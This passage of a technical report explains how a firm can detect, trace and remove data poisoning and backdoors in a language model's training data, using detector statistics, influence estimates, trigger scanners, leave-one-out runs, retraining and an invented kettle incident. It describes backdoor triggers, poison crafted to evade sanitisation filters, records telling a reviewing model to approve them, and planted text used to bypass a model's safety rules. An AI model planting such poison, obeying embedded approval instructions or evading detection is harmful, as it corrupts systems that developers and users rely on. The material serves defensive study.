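A language model can check each record for accuracy, safety and relevance. This should catch dangerous advice and crude advertising, but it is much less effective against records with nothing visibly wrong. The best filter that Furukawa and Oprea tested had an F1 of only 0.378, and most of the configurations they tried found no poison. Language models also failed to distinguish the poisoned reasoning in *Thought-Transfer* from clean reasoning, and all 11 defences tested failed against the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted. A record may also contain instructions telling the reviewing model to approve it.

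A reviewer that reads one record at a time can't notice a pattern across hundreds. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) instead gives an auditing model access to the whole dataset and lets it query both the original model and the trained one before it assigns a risk rating. This takes longer, and some of the evidence is available only after training.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores preference data using the reward model's internal features. It separates the model's activity into 16,384 features, identifies 32 related to safety, and uses these to score about 102,000 preference pairs. Discarding the lowest-scoring pairs made a newly trained reward model better at judging safety. But flipping the labels on a small number of the highest-scoring pairs made safety fall sharply, while general chat performance barely changed. An attacker who can edit labels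 could use the same scores to choose which to flip.

Influence estimates are the most expensive check. As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, an *influence function* estimates how a model's output would change if one training example were added or removed, without retraining. For an output $f$ and a record with training loss $\ell$, the usual approximation for giving that record slightly more weight is

$$-\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell,$$

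where $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss. The formula multiplies the direction in which the record pushes the weights by the output's sensitivity to that push, after correcting for curvature.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses these estimates to find poison in training data for text summarisers. The method relies on the assumption that poisoned records need larger updates than clean ones, because poison has to create an artificial link, while many similar examples support what a clean record teaches. It computes influence for a model with 400 million parameters in under an hour on one graphics processor, then passes the top 20% of records to a second check on their meaning. For the firm, that would be 10,000 records. The assumption could fail if 250 poisoned records all teach the same thing, because removing any one leaves 249 others. It fits hidden traits even less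 well, since each record carries only a faint signal.

### Why most flagged records are clean

Suppose that 250 of the firm's 50,000 records are poisoned, and that a detector catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It finds 225 poisoned records and misses 25. It also flags about 2,488 of the 49,750 clean records. Only about 8% of the roughly 2,713 flagged records are poisoned.

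The low figure comes from the rarity of poison. With a poisoned share $\varepsilon$, a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\varepsilon d}{\varepsilon d + (1-\varepsilon) f}.$$

For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%. Raising the detection rate hardly helps. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images with captions, caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 datasets, while three rival filters averaged between 7% and 47%, but its false positive rate was 5.4%. At those rates, the firm would find 246 of its 250 poisoned records, but only about 8% of the flags would be correct.

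A second detector with the same error rates changes the numbers a great deal, provided that the two make their mistakes independently.

| Rule (invented example) | Poisoned records flagged | Poisoned records missed | Clean records flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 225 | 25 | 2,488 | 8% |
| Both detectors must flag | About 203 | About 47 | 124 | 62% |
| Either detector may flag | About 248 | About 2 | 4,851 | 5% |

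At a minute per record, staff would need about 45 hours to read everything that one detector flags, and five and a half hours to read only the records that two detectors both flag. Reading only the records that both flag would miss nearly twice as much poison. A second perplexity filter would add very little to the first, because both would miss the same fluent text. The firm should combine detectors that rest on different assumptions.

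Knowing which account each record came from can help more. Suppose all 250 poisoned records are among the 20,000 captured conversations and come from 50 accounts, at 5 records each. The firm could investigate only accounts with at least 3 flagged records out of 5. If errors are independent, about 1 in 860 honest accounts would meet that threshold, or about 5 of the 3,950. Nearly all of the 50 dishonest accounts would also meet it, so about nine in ten of the investigated accounts would be dishonest.

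A real detector's errors won't be fully independent. An honest customer with an unusual writing style may have all 5 records flagged, and an attacker whose style the detector misses may have none flagged. The advantage also disappears if the attacker uses 250 accounts with one record each.

The 25 records that a single detector misses may still be enough for an attack. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments gives a success rate of about 67% for 25 poisoned records in a dataset of this size, and about 8% for 10. By that estimate, the detector would have to catch 240 of the 250 records, or 96%, to reduce the success rate to about 8%. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned record can create a backdoor in much simpler models. The proof doesn't require that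 record to evade a filter, so a detector might still catch it.

### Setting thresholds with planted records

The firm can test a detector by planting harmless records, though it can't measure the detector's performance on poison it hasn't found. An engineer writes 400 records that imitate likely attacks, for example by praising an invented product or ending with an odd phrase. The engineer adds them to a copy of the dataset, runs the detectors, and uses the record IDs to keep the test records out of the real training run. The engineer measures the false positive rate on a set of trusted clean records.

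Half of the planted records can be used to choose the threshold and the other half to test it. Using the same records for both would make the detector look better than it is. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) applies a standard inequality to this kind of measurement. With $n$ independent test records, the chance that the measured detection rate is off by more than $t$ in a given direction is at most

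$$e^{-2nt^2}.$$

If the detector catches 180 of the 200 test records, its measured rate is 90%. If the true rate were 80% or lower, the chance of catching that many would be below 2%. With only 50 test records, the same calculation gives 37%, so a test that small is of little use.

The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones. A detector that catches every odd phrase may still miss a slanted product review, so the firm should report a separate detection rate for each kind of test record. The false positive rate may also differ between datasets. Draganov and colleagues set one of their filters to flag 5% of the public Dolly dataset, but the same setting could flag a different share of customer messages, which contain far more typing errors and product codes. The firm should measure false positives on its own trusted records.

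### Quarantining a whole source

*Quarantining* records means keeping them out of training without deleting them, so that the firm can investigate and restore them later. The number of flags in a source can justify quarantining the source even when most of the flags are wrong. At a 5% false positive rate, a clean hub file of 10,000 records should produce about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of about 22. If 250 of the records are poisoned, the expected number rises to about 713, of which about 488 are on clean records. A clean file would almost never produce that many flags by chance.

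Deleting only the flagged records would leave 25 poisoned ones in the file. Quarantining the whole file would remove those too, but the firm would lose a fifth of its dataset. If the publisher provides contributor codes and most of the flagged records come from one contributor, the firm can quarantine that person's records and keep the rest. If the firm confirms even one deliberately poisoned record and can't tell who wrote it, quarantining the file is safer.

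A high count can have an innocent explanation, such as a new file format or a product recall. Before blaming anyone, the firm should compare each source with its past counts and have staff read a sample. The firm should be quicker to quarantine a source it can replace. For instance, another model can supply synthetic answers, but real customers' conversations are harder to replace.

### What happens to unusual but honest records

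Most of these detectors flag rare records, which include those in minority languages and those about uncommon products or unusual problems. Suppose 500 of the 20,000 captured conversations are in Welsh, and the model used to measure perplexity predicts Welsh text poorly. A threshold that flags 5% of all conversations might flag 40% of the Welsh ones. If the firm discarded every flagged conversation, it would lose 200 of the Welsh ones, and the average false positive rate wouldn't show that the losses were concentrated in one language.

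Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features important to a model's performance appear in only a few training examples. Removing everything unusual can therefore make the assistant worse for the customers it already serves least well. It is especially likely to remove messages chosen by active learning, which picks unfamiliar records on purpose. This selection also raises the proportion of any poisoned records among those messages.

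The firm can set a separate threshold for each language and subject, and ask a Welsh speaker to read flagged Welsh records before anyone discards them. But this can protect an attacker who writes in Welsh. If 50 of 500 Welsh records are poisoned and the threshold flags only the top 5%, at least 25 poisoned records remain. People therefore need to read a larger share of the records in a small group than in a large one.

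### Attackers who know the filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five kinds of filter against attacks designed to evade them. The filters removed records that were far from their class average, far from that average along the line between the two class averages, poorly predicted by a trained model, outside the data's main patterns of variation, or far from their nearest neighbours. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Earlier attacks, which were not designed to evade defences, had failed against the same filters.

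In this attack, the attacker places poisoned records close together, so the nearest-neighbour filter treats them as normal. For filters that a few records can't distort, the attacker writes the filter's rule as a constraint and searches for the most harmful records that satisfy it. Poisoned records can do harm without having a high training loss, because the attacker can first choose a bad model that fits the training data well, then build records that make training produce it.

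The attackers in these experiments knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, and the models were simple linear classifiers. Koh and colleagues also allowed records that might look odd to a person. A duplicate check should catch tight groups of poisoned records, so it is worth running one alongside outlier filters.

Spectral signatures, published the same month, partly solve the problem by using learned features, where poison often stands out more than in the raw data. Qi and colleagues later showed that an attacker can keep poison from standing out there too. Other researchers have since tried to make training itself less sensitive to poison. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists several such methods, including heavily varying the training examples, limiting gradients, and having groups of models vote. Voting can guarantee that a fixed number of poisoned records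 won't change a classifier's answer, but Khaddaj and colleagues note that this number must be small for accuracy to stay competitive.

### Provable detection

Some researchers have proved that detection must succeed if certain conditions hold. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as the change in the model's output on examples with that feature when the training set gains one more such example. If $g(k)$ is the average output after training on $k$ examples with the feature, the strength is

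$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

One screening method flags the training examples that contain the strongest feature. A demonstration of the idea used 100,000 models, each trained on a random half of a small image dataset, but the practical detector uses an approximation. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method flags the examples with that feature instead.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, train one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect version. For each input, they find the set of labels that are plausible under each model, and flag the input if the two sets have no labels in common. They prove that an effective trigger attack must produce such disagreements, which would be rare if the suspect data were clean.

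On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the test missed 1.2% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. Against Witches' Brew, a subtler attack that succeeded in 35% of trials, it missed 9% and wrongly flagged 3%. The theorem covers only attacks strong enough to make the poisoned model confidently favour the attacker's label. The method also needs a finite list of labels, so it suits the firm's message categories but not its assistant's written answers.

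*RPP* (2026) gives a guarantee for classifiers based on how their predictions change when random noise is added to an input. It covers only triggers within a certain range of sizes, and a sentence structure used as a trigger has no comparable size. The guarantee in the CLIP-guided study depends on clean and poisoned records having clearly different scores, and it does not cover whether the attack works after training.

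Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could plant a trigger rule that nobody else can work out, just as nobody else can forge the attacker's digital signature. Kaneko proves that this is impossible if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. An attacker who edits the weights directly can get around this result, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that no earlier attack through data alone offered a formal guarantee against detection.

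Kaneko's defender must already have examples that show which inputs set off the backdoor, and getting them is usually the hard part. But a firm that has confirmed 225 poisoned records has many such examples. It could train a small classifier to tell poisoned records from clean ones, then search with it for the 25 that the first detector missed. This should work best if the missed records follow the same rule as the ones already found.

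## Testing the trained model and removing poison that got through

Even a good detector leaves some poison behind, so the invented firm also needs to test the trained assistant before customers use it.

### Trial runs that leave out one source

The firm can train the model once on all the data, then again with each source left out in turn. With four sources, that makes five runs, which use 200,000 records in total and cost about as much as four full runs. Training a smaller model would save money, but training on a 10% sample would be a mistake, because the sample would contain only about 25 of 250 poisoned records and the backdoor might never form.

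Testers then ask all five models the same questions. Suppose the questions are about a product that a competitor wants to disparage, and the testers count the disparaging replies. The next table shows what they might find in three situations, ignoring random variation.

| Trial run (invented example) | Records | Only the hub file is poisoned | Hub file and conversations are poisoned, and either is enough | Hub file and conversations are both needed |
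|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 50,000 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Without conversations | 30,000 | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Without selected messages | 45,000 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Without the hub file | 40,000 | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Without synthetic answers | 35,000 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If two sources are poisoned and either is enough for the poison to work, it will still work when the firm leaves out only one, and the firm might wrongly clear all four. A poisoned base model would give the same results, so the firm should test that model too. The firm can also leave out two sources at a time, which requires six runs and takes about as much compute as three full ones.

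If the behaviour depends on both sources, a drop when one is left out shows that the source contributes to it, but not that anyone poisoned that source. In the *Homeopathic Learning* experiments, clean records helped poison in other records create a backdoor. Leaving out innocent customers' conversations could therefore remove a backdoor that came from poison in the hub file.

Two runs on identical data also differ, because training depends on random choices such as the order of the records. If repeated full runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2 points, so a gap of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. Averaging three runs of each kind lowers that threshold to about 5 points but takes three times as much compute.

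The partial runs also use less data. A model trained without the conversations is trained on 40% fewer records, so it may be worse at everything. To account for this, the firm can train another model for comparison, leaving out 20,000 records chosen at random from all four sources.

The trial runs can't reveal a backdoor if none of the questions contains its trigger, because all five models will look normal. The firm should keep the models anyway, so that if someone later suspects that a phrase is the trigger, testers can try it on all five within an hour.

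### How many questions to ask

If an assistant gives a bad answer to a share $p$ of some kind of question, the chance that $n$ independent questions produce no bad answers is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 300, this is about 4.9%. So if testers ask 300 questions and see no bad answers, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

| To show that the rate is below | Questions needed, with no bad answers |
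|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One bad answer in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Even a rate just below 1% may be too high for the most serious risks, so the firm may want the stricter test for those.

The result applies only to the kind of question the testers asked. Three hundred questions about refunds provide no evidence about product advice, and 300 rewordings of one question are not independent tests. If the firm sells 100 products and wants to ask 300 questions about each, it needs 30,000 answers. A model can judge them for under $300, based on Lambert's estimate that each judgment costs less than a cent.

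The calculation hardly matters when testers don't know the trigger. Suppose a trigger appears in one ordinary message in 10,000 and always works. A test of 300 ordinary questions has about a 3% chance of including it, so the backdoored assistant passes about 97% of the time.

Some backdoors leak into ordinary behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two of the models trained to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present also answered 23% and 45% of such requests without it. A few dozen questions would have exposed either model. Most of the other strong backdoors in the collection were much better hidden.

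### Medical errors that standard tests missed

A planted falsehood needs no trigger, but ordinary tests can still miss it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, and the team had generated 150,000 in a day. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

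The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. This is unsurprising because a general test contains few questions about vaccines. The firm would have the same problem if it relied on a general test to find false claims about one product.

Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's answers with a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links, such as the link between a drug and the disease it treats. The check screens only the model's outputs, so it leaves the poison in the weights and has to run on every answer. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, with an F1 of 85.7%, which together imply a precision of about 80%, slightly below the 81.3% that the review gives. Precision would be lower in normal use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test.

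The firm could build something similar from its product database and compare each answer with the stored prices, delivery times and safety instructions. This would catch a false delivery time but not a disparaging opinion, because the database has no entry to contradict it.

Standard tests can sometimes reveal a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean ones fine-tuned on the same ordinary data. Average ability differed by no more than about 2.5%, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by as much as 10%. The scores were higher in models trained to be negative and lower in those trained to answer harmful requests, so a firm that looked only for falling scores would miss the first kind. The firm would also need a clean model for comparison, which the trial runs may provide.

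### Searching for an unknown trigger

TrojAI, the US intelligence programme that Reese and colleagues describe, began in 2020, and its teams relied mainly on two approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that triggers it. Inversion takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the test models grew. Methods developed for images often failed on language, and adapting them took a lot of work.

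Reese and colleagues, reporting the programme's conclusions, call traditional detection obsolete for large language models, partly because these models have so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token triggers.

Newer scanners avoid searching all of these. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner from Microsoft that makes a model output part of its training data.

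1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups the outputs and looks for strings of characters that recur.
3. It puts short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, and scores each piece by its effect on the model.
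4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over several prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta E(x) + \zeta D(x).$$

A low score is suspicious. $A$ measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate $x$ through *attention*, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which makes $A$ small. $E$ measures the uncertainty of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a particular reply. $D$ measures the probability that the model still assigns to its usual answer.

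The scanner found 36 of the 41 models (88%) trained to give a fixed reply after a trigger, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found five of the six models trained to write insecure code. Because the test included only 13 clean models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, by the same calculation as for test questions.

Inexact versions of a trigger also set off the backdoors, which makes the search easier. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. The last step also needs a measure suited to the type of harm. The researchers used one for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and the firm would need a third for slanted product advice.

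Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a teacher that the firm reaches only through a paid interface. *ICLScan* describes a scanner for such teachers. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it, it found between none and two thirds of the backdoored models, depending on the model family, even when they gave it the exact behaviour to look for.

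Models don't always reproduce their poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own. Their method compares the suspect model with a copy that has learned only its ordinary behaviour. They start from a public model that they assume is clean, and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's *activations*, the numbers inside the network at each layer. They then give both models new prompts. If $h_l(x)$ and $h'_l(x)$ are their activations at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, one version of the score is

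$$s(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l(x) - h'_l(x) \rVert.$$

The copy has never trained on the trigger, so the score should jump when the trigger appears. It also rises for prompts on related subjects, which gives the tester a clue. In tests on eight backdoored models, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and graded each ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect. The grades ranged from about 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. An attacker who knew the method and tried to keep the activations normal couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

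The researchers had deliberately included some groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That seems fair for a backdoor about a well-known subject, but less so for one triggered by an arbitrary phrase. Some prompts will also rank highest even if the model isn't poisoned, so someone has to read them and decide whether it is.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a defender can't find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Every model contains harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when told to. Haselhorst and colleagues' results suggest that defenders can find unusual behaviour more easily than the paper implies, but the paper seems right that they can't tell which of it is malicious without knowing the attacker's goal.

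Hughes and colleagues tested the easier case, in which the defender knows the behaviour but not the trigger. They tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on around 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million replies per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In one model where it ranked first, 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the ranking didn't help identify it. The researchers also put the trigger on the list themselves, but a defender can't list every phrase of several words. Three methods that used the model's gradients to build triggers step by step never recovered the real one. They instead found *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them.

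Weight analysis has also improved since TrojAI. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers one of the trigger's tokens directly from a fine-tuned model's weights. But the method failed on all 16 models when the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method examines and made other changes to those layers. When those changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

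The firm has an advantage over most of these testers because it has its own training data. If a backdoor needs at least 50 poisoned records and its trigger is a fixed phrase, that phrase must occur at least 50 times in the data. An engineer can list the phrases that occur in at least 30 records, remove those that are equally common in trusted text, and test the rest alongside control strings. Testing 3,000 phrases with 20 questions each would take 60,000 replies. This search would miss triggers based on writing style and backdoors that came with the base model.

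### Tracing the behaviour to its records

Once the firm has confirmed a bad behaviour, it needs to find the records that caused it. If it finds one suspicious record, it can use the origin records to find everything else the same contributor supplied. If the firm knows the trigger, a text search may find most of the poison. Otherwise, it can use influence estimates to rank the records by how much they contributed to the bad answers.

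*Concept Influence* (2026) describes a way to rank training records without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. The researchers compared a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning, then looked for the records that had produced the new ones. They tested this on a backdoor in a model with only 33 million parameters, so the method may not work as well on the firm's assistant.

A high rank is only a reason to suspect a record. To test the suspicion, the firm can train one small model without the suspect records and another without an equal number of random records. If the behaviour disappears only in the first model, the suspect records probably caused it.

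### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

| Repair | What the firm does | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier model | Takes minutes | The earlier model may contain the poison too |
| Retraining | Trains the base model again without the bad records | Doesn't build on the poisoned weights | The firm may have missed some records, or the base model may be poisoned |
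| Unlearning | Trains or edits the current model to stop the behaviour | Costs little | The behaviour may survive in another form |

Rolling back to an earlier model is the natural first response because it protects customers while the firm investigates. The firm needs a model from before the first bad record entered a training run, and the origin records show that date. Rollback is usually temporary because the firm loses any improvements made since then.

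Retraining is practical for a firm with 50,000 records. Unlearning is much more attractive to a company that would otherwise have to repeat months of pretraining, but it is far less reliable than retraining. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor without harming the model is an unsolved problem. TrojAI's methods reduced the threat, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model was clean.

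Finding a backdoor inside a model doesn't necessarily reveal what controls it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Many internal features became active whenever the trigger appeared, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off features in the *residual stream*, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, sometimes did.

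Hughes and colleagues tried removing parts of the network. Removing half of the attention heads, or half of another type of layer, cut the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10% or 7%. But the models kept only around three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test, a loss few firms would accept. Backdoors that made replies negative were harder to remove. Removing 90% of the parts raised their success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

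Targeted latent adversarial training looks more promising. It disturbs a model's activations to provoke the bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it improved removal of the bad behaviour in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

After any repair, testers should try more than the known trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that a model can hold several triggers, so removing one may leave others.

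### Whether later training removes poison

Many developers train a model further after the stage at which poison might have entered. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) were the first to test directly whether this further training removes poison introduced during pretraining. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on clean conversations and training them on clean preference data.

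Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after later training. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and worked on up to 100% of prompts. This attack survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Another made the model repeat its private instructions. The third had no trigger, and biased the model's comparisons between products or facts. The fourth attack was meant to make the model answer harmful requests. It failed because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, not because later training removed the poison's effect.

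Newer results are mixed. In the experiments described earlier, later training on clean data removed most of a bias towards one company, but one backdoor survived it and another became inactive without being removed. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model against its own bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect.

Planted text may also have survived the training of a commercial model. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. The text reportedly let users bypass the model's safety rules.

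The firm therefore shouldn't count ordinary later training as a repair. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors and measure what remains of them after training. The firm could extend its similar test of distillation to all of its training, and use the model containing these backdoors to check whether its trigger search and repairs work.

### An incident at the invented firm

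In an invented example, a supervisor notices three weeks after release that nine replies falsely told customers a popular kettle often leaks. The customers' messages are all about the kettle and end with the same unusual phrase. Testers ask 300 different questions about the kettle with that phrase, and the false claim appears in 82% of the replies. With control phrases of the same length, it appears in 3%. The selectivity, which is the difference between the two rates, is 0.79, so the firm treats the phrase as a trigger.

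The firm tests the previous assistant with 300 questions containing the phrase, gets no false claims, and switches back to it that afternoon. The firm also quarantines every customer conversation with the new assistant, because they would otherwise enter the next training set.

An engineer then tests the five trial models, which had looked normal before release because no test question contained the phrase. The model trained without customer conversations makes the false claim in 4% of its replies, compared with 77% to 83% for the other four. This suggests that the conversations are the source. A text search supports this, finding the phrase in 196 captured conversations from 41 accounts and in 16 synthetic answers that the larger model had written from those conversations.

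The 41 accounts supplied 205 conversations, so nine don't contain the phrase. Payment details link the accounts to nine more, which supplied 45 conversations that look harmless. The firm removes everything from all 50 accounts, which is 250 conversations and 16 synthetic answers, leaving 49,734 records. Some of the 54 conversations without the phrase may be genuine, but removing them does almost no harm.

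One team wants to keep the improved assistant and train it on 100 corrective examples, while another wants to retrain from the base model. The firm tries both and uses 300 questions in each test.

| Assistant (invented example) | False claim with the phrase | With the phrase reworded | With control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 82% | 41% | 3% |
| After 100 corrective examples | 2% | 22% | 1% |
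| Retrained on 49,734 records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The corrective examples nearly removed the response to the exact phrase, but the backdoor still worked about one time in five when the testers reworded the phrase. The firm chooses the retrained assistant. It made no false claims in 300 questions of each of the three kinds, which puts the rate below about 1% for each kind, and its answers on other subjects are as good as before.

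Before release, the engineer searches the unlabelled pool for more messages from the same 50 accounts and finds 38, six of which the acquisition function had already selected for labelling. The firm removes those too.
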